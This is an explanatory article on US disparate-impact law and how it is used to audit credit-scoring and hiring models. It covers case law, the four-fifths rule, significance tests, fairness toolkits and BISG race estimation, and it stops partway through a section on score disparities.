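# Disparate-impact testing of credit and hiring models as a precedent for auditing AI systems

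## How can a model that never sees race or sex still discriminate?

Disparate-impact testing checks whether a hiring, lending or housing rule that never mentions race or sex still shuts out one group more than another. US lawyers and regulators developed it to assess diploma requirements and written tests, and there is half a century of case law on it. Lenders, employers and outside auditors now use it on the statistical models that score loan applications and sort résumés.

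Each anti-discrimination statute names the traits, called protected characteristics, on which it forbids discrimination in a particular field. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US employment statute, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer that reserves its better departments for white people plainly violates Title VII, but the case is harder when an employer applies the same rule to everyone and the rule happens to keep out most Black applicants.

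### Griggs v. Duke Power

That harder case came from a power plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department until 1965, and the best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 it had also required a high-school diploma for a first job anywhere except Labor. When it dropped the colour bar in 1965, it made the diploma a condition for moving out of Labor too. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work anywhere but Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests would have turned away about half of them.

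The requirements were the same for everyone, but Black people were much less likely to meet them. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. For the tests, the Court cited a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, in which 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the two tests Duke Power used. Neither pair of figures describes the people who applied at the plant. That hardly mattered here, because the gaps were so wide and the appeals court had clearly agreed that whites did far better on the requirements, but it would matter a good deal if the gap were smaller.

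The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court accepted this but still ruled against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to measuring ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance. A vice president testified only that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general, while white employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions without a diploma. The Court required employers to show that such requirements relate to the job, a defence now known as business necessity. It also said that Congress had not told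 employers to hire less qualified people, so a test that measures fitness for the job can be lawful even if groups pass it at different rates.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as Duke Power did when it kept Black workers in one department. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. The statistical gap alone is called adverse impact, and it isn't enough to decide a case. A disparate-impact case has three steps, according to a Stanford AI Lab guide to the doctrine for machine-learning researchers. The complainant shows that a specific practice caused the disparity, and the employer then offers a business reason for it. The complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another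 practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. In one of the guide's examples, a railway company gave a strength test to applicants for conductor and clerk jobs. The EEOC said the test unlawfully screened out women, and the company paid $3.2 million to settle.

The choice of legal claim can determine whether a lawsuit over automated decisions goes forward. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that wants to keep the disparate-impact doctrine, describes Derek Mobley's suit against Workday in its report *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*. Workday's software screens and ranks job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them; one rejection arrived within an hour. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the disparate-treatment claim,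 because little suggested that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The judge did not decide whether the software had in fact disadvantaged anyone.

### How lenders and employers build these models

A lender builds a credit-scoring model from records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, the model's inputs (missed payments, balances, income and so on), and a label, the outcome the lender wants to predict, typically whether the borrower defaulted. A training procedure searches for the combination of features that best separates those who defaulted from those who repaid. The finished model gives each new applicant a score, such as an estimated probability of default. The lender picks a cut-off, refuses the applicants on the wrong side of it, and often uses the score to set the interest rate for the rest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau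 (CFPB), a federal regulator, examined car-loan companies, and the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that some of the models took more than a thousand inputs. The companies kept an input if it seemed to add anything to accuracy, without measuring how much.

A hiring screen has the same parts, but its label is much less settled. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) surveys the tools on the market. The features may come from résumés, questionnaires, short games, or recorded video interviews in which software measures facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. Hiring has no clean equivalent of "repaid the loan", so the employer or its vendor has to choose what to predict. Common choices are supervisors' ratings, how long people stayed, and resemblance to current employees. The score then ranks the applicants, and the cut-off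 may depend only on the number of interview slots. An average posting draws over 100 candidates, so most will fall below the cut-off, and the next round of training data comes from those who pass it.

### Where the unequal outcomes come from

Neither recipe requires a column for race or sex, yet the results can still be unequal. The usual starting point for explaining why is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law-review article that describes what can go wrong at each step of building a model. The earlier *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) presents the argument to the EEOC in plainer language, and its examples are still good.

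Labels are the most obvious weak point. Training treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so if managers have marked disabled employees down for work as good as anyone else's, the model will give lower scores to applicants who resemble those employees. Fabris and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes skew supervisors' ratings against women and Black employees. Amazon had a similar problem, according to the Leadership Conference, when it trained a recruiting model on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce and the model penalised women's résumés. Even an accurate label can measure the wrong thing. A widely used health-care algorithm was trained on past spending as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health-care system had historically spent less.

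A model can also discriminate because its training data is unrepresentative. Suppose a firm employs a few excellent older workers whose credentials look nothing like those of its many excellent younger workers. The training data contains many examples of the younger workers' pattern and very few of the older workers', so the model gives a strong older applicant a low score. This problem is inherent in credit data, because a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. If it used to turn down most applicants from some group, it has little evidence about whether those it rejected would have repaid.

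A model can also discriminate through features too coarse to tell good candidates from bad ones within a group. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a college's reputation, which may reveal little about an applicant's skill. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended a reputable college. Better information may exist, but it costs money, while the college name is free. The Leadership Conference describes a starker case from tenant screening. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher and a 16-year record of paying rent without fault, was rejected based on a score from SafeRent Solutions. The score did not properly account for vouchers, although housing authorities pay roughly 73% of a voucher holder's rent. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million.

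Biased labels, sparse samples and coarse features all make a model wrong about some people, so a lender or employer has its own reasons to fix them. Proxies are harder to deal with because they can make a model more accurate. A proxy is a neutral feature, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because US neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance could also indicate race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies have kept it. Barocas and Selbst call models like this "too good" and think disparate-impact law is poorly suited to them, because the model may well pass if the employer may legitimately care about turnover and the feature predicts it. They admit that there is no obvious threshold for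 how closely a feature must track race to be a concern, or how useful it must be to justify including it.

A proxy may predict an outcome directly or only through its link to a protected trait. A long commute, for example, could make anyone quit, whatever their race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives an example of the second kind, in which a bank's model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank is not allowed to refuse loans based on marital status, but it notices that a changed surname and the number of joint accounts also correlate with default. Both are related to repayment only through divorce, so a bank that scores them is in effect scoring marital status. A bank could do this deliberately to hide its purpose, though Barocas and Selbst, writing about employers, expected such schemes to be rare because intentional discrimination is hard to prove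 even when it isn't disguised this way.

A model is not necessarily worse than the person it replaces. Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that when a human gatekeeper produces unequal results, the causes are nearly impossible to isolate, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and investigators can measure them under controlled conditions. That seems right, and it is compatible with everything Barocas and Selbst describe, but it is an advantage only if someone measures the outputs.

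### What happens when the column goes

Deleting race or sex from a model's data does little to prevent discrimination, as an invented example shows. An employer wants people who will stay at least a year. It has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, living in two neighbourhoods. It deletes the group column and trains a model on neighbourhood alone, using data on past employees, whose groups were split between the neighbourhoods in the same way. The model scores each applicant by the percentage of past employees from their neighbourhood who stayed at least a year, and the employer accepts anyone who scores 60% or more.

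| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants from group B | 100 | 400 |
| Past employees who stayed a year, case 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Past employees who stayed a year, case 2 | 64% | 46% |

In case 1, the South is a long bus ride away and people from there quit more often, but the quit rate within each neighbourhood is the same for both groups. Everyone from the North passes the cut-off and nobody from the South does, so 400 of the 500 applicants from group A (80%) get in, and 100 of the 500 from group B (20%). Group B's rate is a quarter of group A's, and the US agencies' four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If everyone had been hired, 66% of group A and 54% of group B would have stayed the year, so the cut-off turned a gap of 12 points into one of 60. Putting the group column back would change nothing, because group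 makes no difference to quitting once the model knows the neighbourhood.

In Case 2, neighbourhood makes no difference to who stays. If managers treated everyone equally, 70% of each group would last the year, but managers have been driving out group B, so only 40% of its members did. With the groups mixed in the proportions above, the average is 64% in the North and 46% in the South, so the model accepts exactly the same people as in Case 1. Deleting the group column reduced the discrimination, since a model with that column would have accepted all of group A and none of group B, but some of the effect of the managers' prejudice remains through the postcode. An auditor who looked only at who was accepted could not tell the two cases apart, and they call for quite different remedies.

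The deleted column is also easy to infer from other features. Guessing "A" for every applicant from the North and "B" for every applicant from the South is right 800 times in 1,000, compared with 500 for a coin toss. With three features that are each this informative, and otherwise unrelated, a majority vote among them is right about 896 times. Real features overlap, so each new one adds less, but a model with a thousand inputs can combine many of them. This is why the CFPB examiners worried about variables that act as proxies in combination, which an input-by-input review would miss. The legal scholar Cofone considers blocking the sensitive data ineffective and prefers to alter the training data before a model learns from it.

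### Two questions in one phrase

People often say that such models discriminate on "non-protected features", which can mean two things. One is that using a neutral feature, such as a postcode, harms a protected group. Disparate-impact law addresses this complaint, as does the similar EU law on indirect discrimination. The other is that the people harmed have nothing in common that the law protects. For example, a hiring screen might reject anyone with a year's gap in employment. If a disproportionate share of those gaps belong to women who left work to raise children, a woman may have a claim based on sex. But if the gaps are spread evenly across every protected group, the people rejected have no claim of this kind, even though they lose just as many jobs. Some of the groups that a model disadvantages may have no name, because their members share only a pattern in the data.

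Which traits are protected depends on the statute. Like Title VII, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, but it also covers marital status, age and income from public assistance, so a lender may not reject someone because their income comes from a welfare programme. (These protections remain, but Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the act.) The Fair Housing Act does not forbid discrimination by source of income, even when it is intentional, as the Leadership Conference notes in discussing a 2023 lawsuit. A renter and the non-profit Open Communities sued the property company Harbor Group and its software vendor over a leasing chatbot that automatically rejected people with housing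 vouchers. The Leadership Conference says the chatbot was deliberately configured this way. Because the act does not protect voucher holders as such, the plaintiffs argued that they are disproportionately Black, and Harbor Group agreed in a settlement to stop turning them away. The plaintiffs could not have made that argument if voucher holders had the same racial makeup as other renters, even though the chatbot would still have rejected them.

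## How does the US test work, and what can the four-fifths rule show?

*Griggs* established that an employer can break Title VII without meaning to, but left open how much each side has to prove. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court settled this in employers' favour by requiring them only to offer evidence of a legitimate business reason, which the workers then had to disprove. Congress overrode most of that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII and assigned a burden of proof at each of the three steps.

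### Who has to prove what

The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. This requires identifying the test, interview or rule responsible. Showing that a company's workforce is mostly white isn't enough, since many things could explain that. If the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets the plaintiff challenge the process as a whole. This exception looks useful for challenging a model with a thousand inputs, though a court might treat the model as a single practice anyway.

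Lawyers call a successful first step a prima facie case. It usually rests on statistics, and its only effect is to require the employer to prove that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, gives the question for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Duke Power had never checked whether its own screening did this.

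If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Very few plaintiffs win this way, according to Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. This is hard to prove from outside the company, especially when the model and its training data belong to the employer's vendor. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, instead treat the search for alternatives as part of the employer's defence. That is closer to practice in lending, where regulators may ask a bank to show that it looked for a fairer model, but in a Title VII lawsuit the plaintiff bears the burden of proof.

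### What it means to validate a test

Employers in the 1970s had to deal with several federal agencies, each with its own guidance on tests. In 1978 four of them, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, issued the joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines describe how an employer can validate a test, meaning produce evidence that it measures something the job requires. They accept three kinds of evidence:

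- A criterion-related study compares people's scores with how well they do the job. The employer needs a statistically significant correlation with some important part of the work.
- A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the job itself, like a typing test for a typist.
- A construct study shows that the test measures an underlying trait, such as leadership, and that the trait matters for the job.

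A hiring model is validated only if its predictions correlate with the label for people outside the training data and the label represents an important part of the job. Training alone doesn't establish either, because it only finds features that correlate with the label in the training data. A model could predict very accurately how closely applicants resemble current employees, but that accuracy would not show that it predicts job performance.

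Validation is slow and expensive, and the Guidelines do not require it for a test with no adverse impact. Employers therefore had a strong incentive to avoid adverse impact as the agencies measured it, which made the agencies' rough screening figure very important.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its rules after the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that they were unlawful. The Labor Department has also dropped its regulations containing them, according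 to HR Daily Advisor. Title VII has not changed. As National Law Review points out, an employer would still have to prove business necessity but would lose the agency-approved way of doing so, and it is unclear whether courts would still find the old validation principles persuasive.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies check whether the impact ratio is below 0.8.

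An official set of questions and answers, which Watkins and Chen reprint, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The American Indian ratio is the only one below 0.8, so on this information alone the agencies would see adverse impact only for that group.

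Watkins and Chen traced the 80% threshold to guidance issued in California in 1972 and found no official explanation for the number. According to one account of the drafting, some of those present wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. They wanted a significance test but did not think the state's enforcement staff could run one. Federal officials were using the rule by 1974. By 1978 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to decide which to pursue first.

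The agencies never meant the rule to be rigid. Under the Guidelines, a gap smaller than the four-fifths threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A gap larger than the threshold may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. Courts have been even more skeptical of the rule. The Supreme Court called it no more than a rule of thumb in 1988, and Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

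### Testing whether the gap could be chance

Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. A common one is the pooled two-sample z-test:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the pooled rate, meaning the share of all applicants who were selected. The numerator is the gap between the two selection rates. The denominator, called the standard error, is the typical size of gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of selection. In that case, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. 5% is a conventional cut-off, although courts have also used 1% and 10%.

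The ratio and the z-test can easily disagree, as three invented employers show.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 60% and 51% | 0.85 | 4.05 |
| 20 and 20 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 98% and 90% | 0.92 | 7.5 |

The first employer selects 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women, the same rates as for white and Black applicants in the agencies' own example. The ratio of these rates is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. The pooled selection rate is 1,110 out of 2,000, or 0.555, which gives a standard error of about 0.0222. Dividing the gap of 0.09 by the standard error gives a z of 4.05. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 20,000 tries. If the employer had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 90 more women.

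The second employer selects 10 people from one group and 7 from the other, and fails the four-fifths rule. But with so few applicants, the standard error is about 0.156, slightly more than the gap between the two selection rates, so chance could easily have produced this result. If the employer had picked one fewer person from the first group and one more from the second, the ratio would have been 0.89.

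The third employer selects nearly everyone, and its ratio of 0.92 passes the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 20 people from one group and 100 from the other, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. The employer would fail the rule only if the second group's selection rate fell below 78.4%, and its members would then be rejected almost eleven times as often. Watkins and Chen note that the ratio generally changes when one counts rejections instead of selections. The size of z does not change. The choice of which outcome to count therefore matters a good deal for a lenient screen, where the few people rejected are the ones with a complaint.

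Significance testing still requires judgment. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's expert used a chi-squared test and found one. The parties may also disagree about which population to use for comparison. Watkins and Chen ask whether a court should use the population of Brooklyn or of New York City if women are scarce among the firefighters serving Brooklyn.

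### A fair total does not excuse an unfair step

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a promotion process with more than one stage. Connecticut required candidates for permanent posts as welfare eligibility supervisors to pass a written test before it would consider them. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The impact ratio was 0.68, and the z-test above gives about 3.8. Four Black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued.

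About a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from those who had passed. It promoted 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%). The overall promotion rate for Black candidates was therefore about 1.7 times the rate for white candidates, and the state argued that this "bottom line" answered the complaint. The Guidelines gave that argument some support, because they said the agencies would usually not act against an employer whose overall process had no adverse impact.

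The Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that Title VII protects individuals, so the state could not make up for excluding some Black candidates by promoting others. The dissenters, who included Chief Justice Burger, the author of *Griggs*, thought the majority had confused disparate impact with disparate treatment. They argued that disparate impact is proved by comparing groups, so an employer should be able to answer with figures for the group. That argument has some merit, but the four employees had lost their chance of promotion because of a test that the state had not yet shown to be related to the job, and promoting other people did not justify using that test.

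A résumé-scoring model is often in the same position as Connecticut's test, because applicants it rejects never reach the interviewer who might have compensated for its errors. An employer can't defend the model by pointing to a balanced set of final hires. An auditor also needs to check the whole process as well as each step, because the process can fail the four-fifths rule even when every stage passes. If a group's impact ratio is 0.85 at each of three stages, the ratios multiply to 0.61 overall.

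### How a rule of thumb became a software setting

Many computer scientists know disparate impact as a single number. Watkins and Chen trace this use of the term to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), in which Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{minority group})}{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{majority group})} \le 0.8$$

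This resembles the agencies' rule, but Watkins and Chen list several changes. The agencies said a low ratio would generally be evidence of adverse impact, whereas the formula makes it the definition. The formula drops the exceptions for small samples and unusual applicant pools, the employer's chance to justify the practice, and the plaintiff's chance to propose an alternative. It applies to any yes-or-no decision, not just employment. It also compares only two groups, whereas the agencies compared each racial or ethnic group separately.

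The least obvious change is that the formula divides by the majority's selection rate, whereas the agencies divide by the rate of whichever group has the highest. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority. Under the agencies' method, the majority's impact ratio is 0.67, which is below four-fifths and therefore evidence of adverse impact against it. The formula gives 1.5, which is above four-fifths, so the disparity would not be flagged.

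Free software then spread the 0.8 threshold widely. Aequitas, a toolkit for checking models, treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applied the same range to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people in each group. The documentation for Audit-AI, another toolkit, described 0.8 as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC, but it has never been one. A commercial product for monitoring mortgages also used the threshold, although the federal fair-lending regulations don't mention it.

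Watkins and Chen worry that a company will run such a tool, pass, and believe it has complied with the law. They are right about the law, but their evidence of harm is weaker. They count over 600,000 downloads of the toolkits they surveyed, as of February 2022, but more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which they praise for suggesting no threshold and avoiding the name "disparate impact". The three other toolkits with download figures account for about 284,000. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that Feldman and colleagues chose 0.8 only for notational convenience, that it is hard to show that the 2015 paper caused the threshold to spread, and that they have no data on how the toolkits have affected people. Still, removing the threshold from one tool may not help much. They found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and used the 80% from IBM's toolkit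 instead.

### Looking back at decisions already made

Raghavan and Kim make a broader criticism, which applies to every test that only compares groups' selection rates, including the z-test. They distinguish courts' use of such tests to judge past decisions from developers' use of them to build a model.

Significance tests of past decisions are hard to interpret because the results depend so heavily on the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. The disparity is more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there z is only about 1.6, and the firm would need roughly 145 applicants of each sex to reach 1.96. A platform that selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women has a gap of only one percentage point but a z of about 4.5, higher than that of the first employer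 in the table above. Courts consider the size of the gap and its significance together, without a fixed formula, and Raghavan and Kim think they should do the same with algorithms.

An employer's selectivity also distorts the results. An employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. Another that hires 90% and 73% passes with a ratio of 0.81, even though its gap is 17 percentage points rather than half a point. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first is the greater threat to equal opportunity. A z-test would more readily flag the second employer, since it would need only about 40 applicants from each group to detect that gap, compared with about 5,300 for the first.

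The choice of cut-off also affects the result. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio then depends almost entirely on how selective the employer is.

| Share of group A above the cut-off | Share of group B above the cut-off | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
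| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |

The model is identical in all three rows. A vendor could truthfully report that it passes the four-fifths rule at a lenient cut-off, and a client could then use it to pick the top tenth. Some employers use no cut-off. They work down a ranked list until someone accepts an offer, or an interviewer sees the score and gives it some unknown weight. In those cases, a pass rate at an assumed threshold does not describe what happened to the candidates. Raghavan and Kim add that these tests are poorly suited to tools that write free-form text about a candidate, because these tools make no yes-or-no decision to count.

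### Training a model to pass

A developer can also build the test into training by looking for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. A cruder method, which Raghavan and Kim say is common in practice, is to train a model, check the selection rates, remove the features that contribute to any significant gap, and repeat until the model passes. This can be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination or a way to stop lawsuits at the first step, since a plaintiff who cannot show a disparity never gets to ask whether the model measures anything relevant to the job.

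A model can pass these tests without measuring anything relevant. With enough applicants, a model that picks at random will pass because it selects every group at about the same rate, but it has no value as a hiring tool. An automatic procedure also lacks some of the judgement that an industrial psychologist would bring to choosing between two hiring tests. It ignores any preferences the developer left out of the instructions, such as not relying heavily on where someone went to college.

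Whether a model passes also depends on the data used to test it. Before the model is in use, its developer has to guess who will apply, and a dataset with the right proportions of men and women can still misrepresent their education or work history. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail on those in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim think there may be no useful model that passes in two different places at once, which is a problem for vendors that sell the same model to all their customers.

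This dependence gives firms many ways to cheat. Suppose that in a firm's test data, its model selects 60% of applicants from group A and 40% of the 200 applicants from group B, for a ratio of 0.67. The firm adds 100 unusually well-qualified people from group B, and the model selects 90 of them. Group B's rate rises to 57% and the ratio to 0.94, though the model treats real applicants exactly as before. Where a regulator requires a significance test, the firm can instead use too little data for any gap to be statistically significant. A tool that searches a platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter has no applicants, so the firm may have to decide for itself whether the pool is everyone on the platform or only people in the same industry.

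A regulator could try to prevent this by keeping its own test data, but different models need different inputs, such as video interviews or answers to a particular questionnaire. Collecting a new dataset for every product may be too expensive.

### What else to measure

Developers have one advantage over a court because their training data comes with labels, whereas nobody learns how the applicants rejected by a model in use would have done. Raghavan and Kim therefore propose three further measures for audits before deployment.

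The first is predictive validity, or whether the model works at all. For a yes-or-no model, a firm would report precision (the share of selected applicants who turn out well) and recall (the share of good applicants whom the model selects). It should calculate both at the cut-off it intends to use.

Testing for differential validity means running the same check on each group separately. Imagine 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 in each who would do the job well. A model selects 50 people from each group, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. In group A, 45 of the 50 selected are good choices, but in group B only 25 are, which is no better than random selection. A good applicant has a 90% chance of being selected in group A but only a 50% chance in group B. The employer will also find that its hires from group B do worse on average, and may wrongly conclude that group B has fewer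 good applicants.

The third measure, subgroup calibration, tests whether the same score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group. If 70% of men and 85% of women with the same score stay two years, the model underrates women.

Raghavan and Kim also want firms to document where their labels came from and disclose the choices they made in the audit. They argue that a pass should not protect a firm from later legal claims, because immunity would give it even more reason to pick convenient data. That seems right, since the ratio is so easy to change.

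They would still keep the simple comparison of selection rates. It uses the actual applicants, and it can push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. It also doesn't use labels, so biased labels cannot distort it, whereas the three additional measures all treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In case 2 of the earlier invented example, managers had been driving out group B. The model gave everyone from the North a score of 64%, but only 40% of past employees from group B had lasted the year, so a calibration check would suggest that the model was too generous to group B. But the impact ratio was 0.25, which would require the employer to explain itself under Title VII.

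## How are credit models tested when the lender does not know applicants' race?

An auditor has to know each applicant's race to compare approval rates by race. Mortgage lenders collect this information because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to report it, but most other US lenders don't have it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask, so that loan officers cannot act on the answer. The CFPB's 2026 rewrite of Regulation B kept the limits on what lenders may ask, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers. A car lender that wants to know whether its model turns away too many Black applicants therefore has to estimate which applicants are Black.

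### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB has used in its own examinations of lenders. It combines two facts from the census: how common a surname is within each racial group, and the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the version of Bayes' rule that it uses:

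$$\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto \Pr(\text{surname} \mid \text{race}) \times \Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{place})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two numbers on the right for each race, then divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an invented surname in an invented neighbourhood:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
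|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the neighbourhood | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| People with this surname, per 1,000 in the group | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability | 70% | 28% | 2% |

The products add up to 2.15, and 1.5 divided by 2.15 is 70%. If the same person moved to a neighbourhood that was 5% Black, 90% white and 5% Hispanic, the estimate would fall to 21% Black and rise to 77% white. Estimates are more certain for some names. For the surname Diaz in ZIP code 90403, BISG gives an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

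The multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, and they often aren't. For example, White, Black, Korean and Chinese Americans all have the surname Lee. BISG raises the chance that a Lee is Asian if the neighbourhood is heavily Indian, even though few Indians have that name. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) partly corrects these errors by adjusting the estimates until their totals match survey figures for each state's racial makeup.

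The lender still has to turn probabilities into groups. It can count people as Black only if their probability passes a threshold such as 80%, or it can assign everyone to their most likely race. The civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax used fractions instead when it monitored the online lending platform Upstart. In its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), an applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a Black applicant and half a white one. The firm did not test for disparities against American Indian or multiracial applicants, because BISG is too unreliable for those groups.

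### How the estimate distorts the disparity

The measured disparity can be badly wrong even if every probability is correct. Suppose 2,000 people from one neighbourhood apply for loans, 1,000 with each of two surnames. The lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.75.

| | First surname | Second surname |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 800 | 200 |
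| White applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Approved | 640 | 760 |

The auditor doesn't know anyone's race, but BISG correctly estimates the chance of being Black at 80% for the first surname and 20% for the second. The auditor therefore credits Black applicants with 80% of the first surname's approvals and 20% of the second's, or 512 + 152 = 664 out of 1,000. White applicants get the other 736. The measured ratio is 664/736, or 0.90. Almost two-thirds of the gap has disappeared because white applicants with the first surname, whom the lender approves more often than Black applicants, count mostly as Black.

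*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) concludes that BISG's errors generally shrink measured disparities in this way. The paper's correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other known characteristics. In the example, the difference in approval rates between the surnames must then come from race. Raising the Black share by 60 points lowers approvals by 12 points, so raising it by 100 points would lower them by 20, which is the true gap. A fuller version of the correction, tested on North Carolina's voter file, which records race, cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover lending, where the assumption could fail if, say, some surnames are more common among recent immigrants, who have short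 credit histories.

A threshold can instead make the measured gap too large. Applicants are counted as Black only if their name and address both strongly suggest it, so many of those counted live in segregated neighbourhoods, where incomes may be lower than among Black applicants in general.

### Measuring approvals and scores

For approvals, lenders use the impact ratio, as in the example above. Interest rates and risk scores have no yes or no to count, so for these they use the standardised mean difference (SMD):

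$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{protected group's average} - \text{comparison group's average}}{\text{standard deviation across all applicants}}$$

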